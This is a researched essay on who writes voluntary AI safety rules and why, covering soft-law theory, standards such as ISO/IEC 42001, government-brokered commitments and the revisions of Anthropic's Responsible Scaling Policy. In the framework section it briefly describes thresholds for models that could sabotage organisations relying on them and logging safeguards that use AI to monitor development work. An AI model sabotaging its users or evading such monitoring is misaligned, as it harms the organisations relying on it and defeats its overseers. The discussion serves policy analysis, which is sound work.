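# Who Writes the Voluntary Rules of AI Safety, and What They Gain from Writing Them

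## What is the soft law of AI safety, and who are its authors?

Soft law consists of rules that set real expectations of conduct but that a government cannot directly enforce. Many of the written rules on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) are soft law. Companies publish policies on how they will test their models, engineering societies draft standards, industry groups issue guidance, and governments make nonbinding recommendations. Ignoring such a document is not in itself illegal, but a firm's customers, insurers and auditors may still hold the firm to it, so it matters who wrote it and what they stood to gain.

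Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined soft law in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as instruments that "set substantive expectations that are not directly enforceable by government". On a Carnegie Council podcast (2021), he counted company self-regulation, professional codes and voluntary government programmes as soft law. He also pointed out that the US Federal Trade Commission can enforce such commitments indirectly, by acting against a company for deceiving the public if it promises to follow a code and then does not.

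Hard law, meaning statutes and binding regulations, applies whether or not a firm agrees to it, and courts or regulators can punish a breach. Soft law lacks that enforcement, and governments write plenty of it too. Liu (2026) gives a recent American example in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*. Under Executive Order 14409, which the Trump administration issued in June 2026, companies may submit unreleased frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) for federal risk assessment up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The order rules out mandatory licensing, and a company that declines to submit its models faces no legal penalty.

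Some legal scholars find Marchant's definition too loose. Rochel (2022), in *Learning from the Ethics of AI*, coded 41 ethical guidelines and concluded that what counts as soft law depends on how "legal" one thinks a norm must be. Nearly any definition includes a United Nations text, but only a broad one includes a company's ethics page. A broad definition is more useful for studying authorship because it doesn't exclude any author at the start.

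### The documents

A voluntary framework is any document of recommended practices that a firm may adopt, whoever wrote it. These frameworks vary widely in form. The table draws mostly on the typology in Schiff's *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (2026) and on examples from Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*.

| Form | What it contains | Current example | Who issued or endorsed it |
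|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Broad values, such as fairness or accountability | OECD AI Principles (2019, updated 2024) | The OECD, an organisation of governments |
| Company policy | A firm's rules for its own staff and products | Responsible AI Standard | Microsoft |
| Consortium guidance | Advice agreed among several organisations | Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment | Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded |
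| Checklist | A short list of risks or steps to work through | Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications | OWASP, a non-profit body for software security |
| Certification scheme | Criteria, and a procedure for awarding a certificate | CertifAIEd | IEEE, an engineering society |
| Technical standard | A specification that a recognised standards body adopts by a set procedure | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies |
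| Code of practice | Commitments that help signatories meet duties in a law | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Endorsed by the European Commission |

Company policies include the frontier safety framework, in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A technical standard differs from the other forms in that it goes through drafting, comment and a vote, but its content may be no stricter than a checklist's.

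The categories also overlap. A standard begins as a voluntary document, but Schiff notes that it may become compulsory in practice once a legislature refers to it in a statute. European law has a formal version of this, the presumption of conformity, under which regulators presume that a firm following certain standards meets the legal requirements those standards cover. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes codes of practice as similar practical tools that do not carry this presumption.

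Nobody could follow all of these texts. Schiff analysed 517 entries in the AI Standards Hub, a database run by Britain's Alan Turing Institute, and that figure covers only standards. Some entries are successive versions of the same standard, so there are fewer distinct standards. A firm still has to choose among them and can choose the ones that suit it.

### Checking a claim to be safe

Conformity assessment is the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" by a product or organisation, according to the definition that NIST's *Conformity Assessment* entry reproduces from the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000. It includes testing, inspection and certification. ISO classifies assessors by their interest in the outcome: the supplier is the first party, the buyer the second, and an independent body the third. A supplier that vouches for itself makes a declaration,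 while only a third party can issue a certificate. Neither a declaration nor a certificate gives the buyer a legal guarantee, according to the text of the same standard reproduced on Gaia-X's *Attestation* page.

The body that writes a standard does not always check compliance with it. ISO, for example, issues no certificates and sends firms to outside certifiers, which are paid by the organisations they judge. Schiff suspects that this could pull the whole market towards lower and simpler standards, though this is an argument, not a measured effect.

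A management system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, while a product standard covers how a product must perform or what tests it must pass. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, which ISO describes as requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system within an organisation. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can earn the certificate by running its AI management system as the standard requires. Because the certificate covers only that system, an applicant whom the software misjudged could not learn from it how accurate the software is.

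The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's scientific service, observes that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI. The EU AI Act is meant to protect individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights, and a system can serve an organisation's objectives very well without doing so. For this reason the Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system the Act requires, and asked for a new standard. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) lists the draft as prEN 18286. European bodies have also adopted ISO/IEC 42001. The Slovenian edition, which SIST published in May 2026, carries the "EN" prefix of a European standard, but that prefix alone brings no presumption of conformity.

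Much of what a product standard requires is also process, rather than fixed pass marks. The Joint Research Centre accepts that a general standard may be unable to set an accuracy threshold for every high-risk system, and expects it to regulate how a provider chooses and justifies the threshold. Schiff describes a trade-off between procedural requirements and performance targets. An auditor can more easily verify that a firm followed a procedure, but the exercise may shrink to box-ticking. Performance targets give firms more freedom in their methods, but are harder to audit and easier to game.

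### The authors

AI developers write the rules closest to the technology. They fund the work themselves and decide who takes part, usually their own staff. Security vendors, which sell tools for protecting AI systems, can publish guidance in the same way.

Consultancies and certifiers make their money from organisations that need to understand a rule or prove they meet it. Anybody may publish advice about someone else's standard. DQS, an accredited certification body, has its own guide to ISO/IEC 42001. But such a firm can change the standard's wording only if it has a seat on the drafting committee.

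Volunteer and membership bodies are more open. IEEE assembled the second draft of its *Ethically Aligned Design*, a document of more than 250 pages, from the recommendations of over 250 experts, according to Marchant. The Partnership on AI began with companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon and later admitted charities including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Dues, sponsors and grants typically fund these bodies, and the drafters mostly give their own time or their employer's.

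Standards committees are more restrictive about who can join. An expert who wants to work on CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the joint committee that drafts the standards for the EU AI Act, must apply through a national standards body. Standards bodies raise money by selling copies of their texts, and the European Commission gives grants for secretariats and for hiring experts. One EU-backed programme, StandICT, has paid over €7 million to more than 900 European experts for work in international standards bodies. That averages about €8,000 each, which could help cover travel but is far less than a salary.

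Governments pay for writing their rules from taxes, and officials decide whom to consult and usually control the final text. The OECD, for example, adopted its principles after long consultations with policymakers, academics and industry leaders, as Pasqua recounts.

One person can belong to several of these groups. Marchant, who studies soft law, has also chaired the IEEE working group on a recommended practice for how organisations govern AI.

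### The Arizona State University survey

The largest count of AI soft law covers only programmes that had appeared by 31 December 2019. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, then a fellow at the same university, reported its results in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. They ran a scoping review, a search meant to map everything of a certain kind, and included programmes that fit the definition of soft law and dealt with the governance of AI methods or applications. They found 634, the earliest from 2001, and labelled each with up to 107 variables and themes. Earlier inventories were far smaller. *Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an article in an IEEE magazine, mentions inventories of over 150, 80 and 36 documents, though these covered only ethical guidelines and frameworks.

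Governments were the most frequent authors. The public sector alone created 36% of the programmes, and alliances of government, companies and non-profits created another 21%. *Soft law 2.0*, a longer summary on the OECD's AI site, gives regional figures. In the United States, governments led about 24% of programmes and private firms about 23%. In Europe, governments alone led 51% and private firms 1.4%.

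These shares count every document equally, so a ministry's strategy paper counts for as much as a standard that a thousand firms apply. Of the 634 documents, 344 were recommendations or strategies, 158 were statements of principles, only 60 were standards, and 16 were certification or voluntary programmes. The survey is good evidence that soft law is more than industry self-regulation, but it is weak evidence about who wrote the texts that companies follow.

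About 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Gutierrez and Marchant counted internal measures such as staff training and ethics committees along with outside verification, so the share with anything resembling a penalty must be lower. But they could see only what organisations chose to publish, so some programmes may have had mechanisms they missed. Gutierrez also told the Carnegie Council that the search had focused on English-language programmes and relied on Google Translate for others.

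The survey also had a sponsor, the Charles Koch Foundation, which funded the wider project (Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael, 2021). The project's stated aim was to make soft law more trustworthy and effective. The low enforcement figure does not make soft law look effective, so there is no obvious sign that the funding biased the count.

The bigger limitation is the age of the data. The search closed before ISO/IEC 42001 appeared and developers began publishing frontier safety frameworks, both in 2023, and before the EU had an AI Act or a code of practice to support it. The 36% therefore can't be used as the government share of AI safety rules today.

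### Why rely on soft law at all?

Marchant's main argument for soft law is that technology changes faster than legislatures can act, which scholars call the pacing problem. An organisation can adopt a code in months and revise it when the facts change, without the formal steps of rulemaking. Marchant recalled a private meeting on nanotechnology some 15 years earlier at which every US federal agency present said that binding rules first needed definitions and measurement methods, that these would take about ten years, and that until then the agencies would rely mainly on soft law and existing regulation.

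In 2019 Marchant thought it "safe to say" that comprehensive regulation of AI would not arrive for some time. He was right about the United States, where federal AI bills were still stuck in Congress in September 2026, according to Liu. In Europe, however, the Commission proposed the AI Act barely two years later, and it entered into force in August 2024. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) describes a worldwide shift of emphasis from soft law to hard law. Soft law's speed advantage also depends on its form. A company can rewrite its own policy at will, but a standards committee has to reach consensus, and the Joint Research Centre reported that work on the AI Act's standards was going more slowly than the participants had expected.

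The second argument is expertise. Liu notes that public agencies often lack the resources or the closeness to industry needed to write technical rules. Legislators routinely delegate details. Schiff cites a study in which more than 99% of major US laws from 1947 to 2016 gave agencies meaningful responsibility. But agencies answer to elected politicians. Schiff warns that when the details go to a standards body or a consortium instead, responsibility passes to organisations that are relatively opaque and sometimes captured, meaning that the regulated industry has steered them towards its own interests. The expertise is real, but much of it belongs to people whose employers will have to follow the rules.

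Soft law also crosses borders easily because it doesn't depend on one country's jurisdiction. The Arizona State database covers more than 60 countries and regions, but about 54% of the programmes came from the United States, Europe or international organisations, so much of the world mainly receives rules that others wrote.

Even soft law's defenders concede that it can't be enforced, which Marchant calls its "Achilles' heel". Responsible firms comply, but others stay away or sign up only for show. The wording is often so general that nobody can tell whether a firm has complied, and the public gets less reassurance than a regulator would provide. Marchant concluded in 2019 that soft law is a second-best solution, but often the only one available.

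Marchant's remedy is indirect enforcement. An insurer can refuse liability cover to a firm without a risk management programme, as some insurers did with nanotechnology, and a business partner can demand a certificate before signing a contract. A legislature can offer a safe harbour, which shields a firm from some liability if it followed a named framework. Gutierrez and Marchant accept that soft law depends on such incentives because the government cannot impose a fine.

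## Why would anyone write safety rules that no law requires?

Writing rules takes up the time of engineers and lawyers, and a published promise gives journalists, customers and regulators something to hold the firm to. A firm that cared only about this year's costs would publish no rules. Economists and political scientists have several explanations for why firms publish them anyway, and they developed most of these by studying chemical plants, railways and product standards long before AI safety frameworks existed. One company can have several of these motives at once, but the explanations predict different things about when rules appear, how strict they are and what the author does next.

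### Problems that firms share

Some standards exist because an industry's products have to work together. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* gives the examples of Bluetooth, which technology companies developed together, and Wi-Fi, which came out of IEEE. Such standards hardly need enforcement, because a laptop maker that departs from the Wi-Fi specification ends up with a laptop that can't connect to anyone's router. If AI safety rules are written for this reason, firms should join readily and comply without audits.

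Like Wi-Fi, agreed names for types of attack and a common format for reporting incidents become more useful as more firms adopt them. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is different, because a developer that skips the tests still has a working model to sell, and probably sooner. So the Wi-Fi comparison explains agreement on vocabulary much better than it does agreement on costly precautions.

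Firms may take costly precautions because they fear that a disaster at one company will hurt them all. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry's trade association surveyed public opinion. *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Lyon, Regulation, 2003) reports that Americans trusted chemical firms about as little as they trusted tobacco and nuclear power firms, although most chemical firms had nothing to do with Bhopal. The association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of health, safety and environmental commitments, and made it a condition of membership. A former president of the association called it "the industry's franchise to operate". If this theory is right, rules should follow accidents or near misses, and careful firms should care most about binding their careless competitors.

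Responsible Care also had a less public-spirited aim, which Lyon, an economist, lists beside the first: forestalling government intervention. (Whether its members then behaved more safely is a separate question.)

### Heading off a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this second aim formally by adapting the economics of market entry, where an established firm tries to deter a newcomer. In their version the newcomer is the public, which can "enter" politics and demand a law. To do so, people have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. If firms voluntarily do enough, a law would add too little to justify that effort.

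Suppose a law would give the public benefits worth 100, and campaigning for it costs 30. If firms do nothing, the public campaigns and nets 70. If firms instead adopt voluntary measures worth 71, a law would add only 29, less than the campaign costs, so nobody campaigns. The public gets 71, one more than it would have netted under the law. The firms also benefit, because they provide 71 instead of 100 and choose how to do it.

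The threshold in this example is 70, which is what the public would have netted by campaigning: the benefit of the law minus the cost of the campaign. So as long as everyone can see what the measures are worth, pre-emption succeeds only if it leaves the public at least as well off as campaigning would have.

The result reverses once the firm can make its measures look better than they are. Suppose the real measures are worth 40, but the firm's framework makes them look worth 71. People still believe a law would add only 29, so they don't push for one. They end up with 40, 30 less than they would have netted under the law.

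| Case | Real value of the measures | Value the public sees | Does anyone campaign? | What the public nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms do nothing | 0 | 0 | Yes | 100 − 30 = 70 |
| Honest framework | 71 | 71 | No | 71 |
| Inflated framework | 40 | 71 | No | 40 |
| Inflated framework, exposed | 40 | 40 | Yes | 100 − 30 = 70 |

Lyon argues that the public is unlikely to lose from self-regulation, because citizens who have not spent their resources campaigning for a law can still do so later. This assumes they can find out when self-regulation is falling short. Outsiders can measure what a chemical plant releases, but they know much less about what an AI developer tested and what it skipped. Their main source may be the developer's own report.

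Another assumption is that the public acts as one person, but a few activists usually pay for the campaign while everybody shares the benefit. Suppose the activists receive only 40% of whatever a law adds but pay the whole 30. If firms do nothing, the activists expect 40 and still campaign. But voluntary measures worth just 26 are now enough to stop them, because the law would then add only 74 and their share would be 29.6, less than the 30 they would pay. The public ends up with 26 instead of 70, without anyone being deceived.

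If the model is right, voluntary measures should grow with the threat of a law. Maxwell and his co-authors tested this with data on toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat. They found that a growing threat led firms to cut their releases. The proxy is imperfect, since places where more people join such groups may also have greener customers and employees. If the law in the example had less than a 30% chance of passing, the expected gain from a campaign would fall below its cost even against firms that did nothing, so on this theory firms would have no reason to offer anything.

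Governments also run voluntary programmes, and Lyon thinks these tend to appear when there is no serious threat of a law. In 1993 the Clinton administration gave up on an energy tax after fierce opposition, and later that year offered subsidies and voluntary efficiency programmes instead. Lyon worries that firms that expect a subsidised programme if a law fails will have more reason to fight the law, and less reason to regulate themselves in the meantime.

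### Selling a good name

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash proposed a theory in which legislators matter less. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), they analyzed ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, as a club. The main burden of membership is following the rules. In return, members can use a label that outsiders can't, and each can benefit from its reputation without reducing the benefit to the others.

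A club must require enough of its members for the label to mean something, but not so much that nobody joins. It must also stop members from slacking once they join, which takes audits, disclosure or penalties. A club that never checks will attract firms that want the label without doing the work, and careful firms will then have little reason to stay. The theory predicts that membership does little to improve conduct unless the club enforces its rules. It also predicts that firms will join even where no law threatens them, as long as their customers care and can't inspect the product themselves.

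A company buying AI software is in roughly that situation, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could work as such a label. The weak point is the checking, because the audited firm pays the auditor.

### Getting ahead of competitors

Firms gain together in the explanations so far, but a single firm can also use voluntary rules against its competitors. The chemical company DuPont was the world's leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but by the 1970s its patents had expired and margins were low. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production by 1999. When stronger evidence of damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop all production by 1999. By June 1990 governments had tightened the treaty to a full phase-out by 2000. DuPont had a substantial lead in substitutes and, according to Lyon, gained more than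 any other company.

Economists call this raising rivals' costs, an idea that Innes and Sam (2008) credit to a 1983 paper by Salop and Scheffman. The rule may cost its author money too, so long as it costs competitors more. DuPont's promise worked as a signal, because a regulator who sees one firm volunteer can infer that the others could comply at a modest cost. Lyon considers such a signal more credible than lobbying. The public doesn't necessarily lose, and Lyon thinks the environmental benefit in this case probably outweighed any harm to competition.

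A firm's lobbying helps distinguish this motive from pre-emption. After publishing its framework, a firm that wants to raise its rivals' costs asks the government to make it compulsory, while a firm that wants to head off a law can publish the same framework and argue that no law is needed.

Firms can also gain a less visible advantage by influencing standards committees, as Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli describe in *The New Global Rulers* (2011). A technical problem usually has more than one workable solution, and a committee has to pick one. Firms that already use the chosen solution carry on as before, while the others have to redesign their products or change their procedures. Firms that get involved early with good information have the advantage, because a draft becomes harder to change as work goes on. Büthe and Mattli emphasise the role of national institutions. In their account, Europe's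 coordinated hierarchy of standards bodies informs firms early and presents a single position abroad, while America's many competing standards organisations often do neither. A large American company with excellent technology can therefore lose to a better-organised European industry.

A first mover that brings its own test procedure to the first drafting meeting may be happy with a demanding standard, as long as the standard uses that procedure. Measuring how strict the final text is would miss this kind of gain.

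### Capture, and how to prove it

The best-known theory of industry influence is about government regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their advantage. The state can coerce, which no firm can do, and Stigler listed four things an industry might want from that power: subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. Subsidies are less attractive than they look because they draw in newcomers who then share them, so Stigler predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. He noted that America's Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

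Stigler also compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were tighter in states with short average rail hauls, where trucks competed most directly with trains, which would make sense if the railways had shaped the rules. But Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that safety could also explain the pattern, because thinly populated states would have both longer rail hauls and less danger from heavy trucks. They also note that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within a decade of Stigler's article, which fits poorly with the theory that industries obtain regulation to keep competitors out.

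A newcomer can ignore a voluntary framework because it has no coercive power. Stigler's theory starts to apply when a government gives the framework some force, for instance through a safe harbour or the presumption of conformity. From then on, its authors share in the state's power.

People now use the word "capture" for almost any rule that a company likes. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, wanted a stricter test. To claim capture, on their account, one has to:

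1. give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to challenge it;
2. show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A motive isn't enough to prove that an industry has captured its regulator, and neither is a benefit, because a rule that serves the public may also happen to suit the industry. In 1892, for example, the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to come round to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of early capture, but it is only a prediction by a lawyer with a stake in the outcome, not evidence of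 what the commission went on to do.

Industry presence doesn't meet the test either. Suppose company employees hold 60% of the seats on a committee, and an early draft requires outside testing of AI systems, but the final version lets developers test their own. A critic would have to explain why outside testing serves the public interest, then show that the companies pushed for the change and that their push caused it, since the committee might have made the change because there weren't enough qualified testers. The attendance list wouldn't prove any of this. The charge that industry has captured JTC 21 needs the same kind of evidence.

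The first step is easier in Europe. Writing for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that one possible baseline is the public interest as expressed in enacted statutes. Critics in Europe can compare a standard with the AI Act. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so critics of an American framework first have to argue about what the public interest is.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the value of a rule but the public is still better off than with no rule, while under strong capture the public would do better to scrap the rule or replace it entirely. Capture can also loosen rules as well as tighten them. They call the loosening kind "corrosive capture" and think it accounts for much of the recent concern about regulators.

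They admit that their test, which requires proof of intent, will miss some real cases of capture. That matters more for soft law than for an agency's rules. A company can write its framework in private and a committee can keep its drafts confidential, so failing to prove capture is only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

### Asking the experts about AI

The most detailed study of these questions in AI policy is an interview study. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. Wei and colleagues asked which routes industry was using to influence American policy on general-purpose AI. The six most common answers were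 these:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research, or supplying the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about AI systems, or releasing only flattering ones |
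| Status | 7 | Relying on the prestige of executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsoring content and events, or cultivating journalists |

Agenda-setting includes voluntary frameworks. Interviewees mentioned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and companies' 2023 commitments to the White House, and one said that such announcements in effect set "the agenda for regulation". Another thought the earliest stage of lawmaking, before a draft exists, might be the most important, which is close to Büthe and Mattli's point about committees. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting isn't always harmful and that self-regulation is often beneficial.

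Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy. The majority worried that rules would be too weak or that there would be none, the kind of capture Carpenter and Moss call corrosive. Only three discussed using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another interviewee, a former congressional staffer, said large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up, a motive like DuPont's.

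The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how much influence passed through it. Wei and colleagues did not pick interviewees at random. They showed each one a list of possible channels before asking which mattered, which may have encouraged people to agree with items they wouldn't have raised themselves. They contacted nobody then working at a company that develops general-purpose models, so the people who know most about the companies' motives are missing. The study also left out ways in which industry influence might benefit the public. It took place early in 2024, before anyone had enforced a law on general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the EU.

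Even the harder figures in the study measure only industry's presence. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, and accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held that year. Under the three-part test, these figures only help an investigator decide where to look. Wei and colleagues also had trouble establishing a baseline for what AI regulation should achieve. Their interviewees gave 14 different goals, and although preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, they agreed little on the rest.

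### The case for leaving it to private rules

Some writers accept much of this but still prefer private rules. Thierer (2023), in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, starts from the pacing problem and argues that uniform, top-down mandates are unlikely to work. Congress has failed to pass major technology bills even when they had wide support, and agencies have fallen behind on the AI tasks that existing laws and orders give them. Thierer wants companies, professional bodies and civil society to develop best practices together, with government convening them. Consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts would deal with developers that break their promises. Thierer accepts that some rules may eventually be needed in advance, but wants governments to try existing remedies first.

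Brookings adds that AI has too many uses for any set of agencies to supervise, and that most of those uses are low-stakes. It would reserve regulation for cases such as self-driving cars, where failures can kill. Brookings discloses that Microsoft supports the programme behind the paper and that Google and IBM fund the institution generally. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this funding shows only a motive.

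Others use the theory of capture to argue against government regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who hurry to protect the public may expose the public to capture, because they know little about the technology and have to ask the dominant companies about it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places less weight on the risk from those companies, which it says have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It argues that the greater risk is that teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and many others whose income AI threatens would try to sway a central regulator.

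These are good reasons to distrust a regulator but weaker reasons to trust a private drafter, because the expertise comes from the same companies either way, and in a private framework those companies may also write the final text. Carpenter and Moss reject the inference that a rule should be dropped because industry influences it. If capture is weak, the public loses when the rule is dropped, and industry may itself be behind the campaign to drop it. Similarly, Wei and colleagues noticed that some of the companies warning about capture in AI seemed to have their own interests in mind.

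Thierer's backstop also works better for small harms than for catastrophic ones. A court can compensate a customer whom a chatbot misled about a refund, because the victim is identifiable, the loss is modest and the company can pay. If a model helped someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, a judgment years later would do little for the victims, and the damages could exceed everything the developer owns. Private rules on such risks have to prevent the harm, so they depend heavily on what the developer stands to gain from making them strict.

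## What do AI developers gain by writing their own safety rules?

AI companies have published general principles for years, but most of their promises about catastrophic risks date from 2023 or later. Governments asked for several of these promises and publicised them, but let the companies decide which models were too dangerous and which precautions were enough.

### From White House promises to company policies

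In July 2023 seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. The Biden administration brokered the deal, according to the Associated Press article *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). Eight more companies signed that September.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) does not name its drafters. In it, the companies agreed to red-team their models, which means having testers try to make them misbehave, and to publish reports on what the models could and couldn't do. But the commitments don't specify any test result that would stop a release. The promises about particular models also covered only those more powerful than the frontier at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that only matched GPT-4 therefore had no duty under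 them to test or report.

The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the administration called them a first step towards binding obligations. On paper, then, neither presented them as a substitute for a law.

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments announced the text, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments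 went well beyond the White House text, but the companies set the thresholds themselves, with advice from governments where they thought it appropriate.

Anthropic had already published such a framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit. In effect, the governments took a format that developers had invented and asked the rest of the industry to use it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

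Company authorship was more direct in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pitched the idea at a state dinner and then drafted the text, according to press reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) attributes at least part of this account to one unnamed source familiar with the matter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, while Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and board oversight, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

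### Inside one framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December. It covers only catastrophic risks and has four capability thresholds. Two are for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. A third is for models that could sabotage the work of organisations that rely on them, and the fourth is for models that automate research, especially AI research.

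A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if the rate of AI progress doubles, or the company expects it to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one. If developers normally triple both computing power and algorithmic efficiency each year, the combined yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years give a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled when a single year brings that much.

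There is no fixed test for whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic wrote that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine this or which safeguards will be enough. Instead, it publishes a risk report every three to six months with its evidence and reasoning.

Anthropic lists its own planned safeguards, such as keeping central logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for problems. It separately lists safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but does not promise to meet these on its own. For the research threshold, it thinks every developer should make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe.

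Suppose Anthropic's staff conclude that a new model may be able to automate research. Internal experts draft the risk report and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company goes ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks anyway.

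Outside reviewers must see the report if the model has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic picks the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval, and they can't have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't stop a release.

The same two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but doesn't have to give earlier notice or ask for outside comments. A standards committee would have to circulate a draft and hold a vote.

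### The revisions

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since 2023. The table lists the changes that most affected its obligations. The last column is an assessment of their direction, not Anthropic's own description.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Extends the interval between full evaluations from three months to six; adds a threshold for AI research | Mixed |
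| 2.1, March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the next level's tests before models reach the current level; adds a weapons threshold | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stops requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders at the security level then coming into use | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the unconditional promise to hold back without adequate safeguards; adds regular risk reports | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
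| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel weapons around replacing scarce specialists, but lowers the scale of harm it covers | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Guarantees unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; requires disclosure of redactions | Mixed |

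Anthropic first extended its deadline for evaluations after a small breach. In its first-year review, it disclosed that it had finished one round three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It argued that the three-month deadline had led to rushed tests and that six months would produce better ones. This may well be right, and a company that wanted to hide its failures would not have reported a three-day delay. But Anthropic could decide for itself that the deadline was the problem, whereas a regulator with nothing to lose by waiting might have asked for better tests within three months.

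Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month it first applied it to a model. It explained that the main danger came from many people getting around a public model's restrictions, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little risk. Outsiders would have trouble checking that judgement because it depends on who has access to what inside the company.

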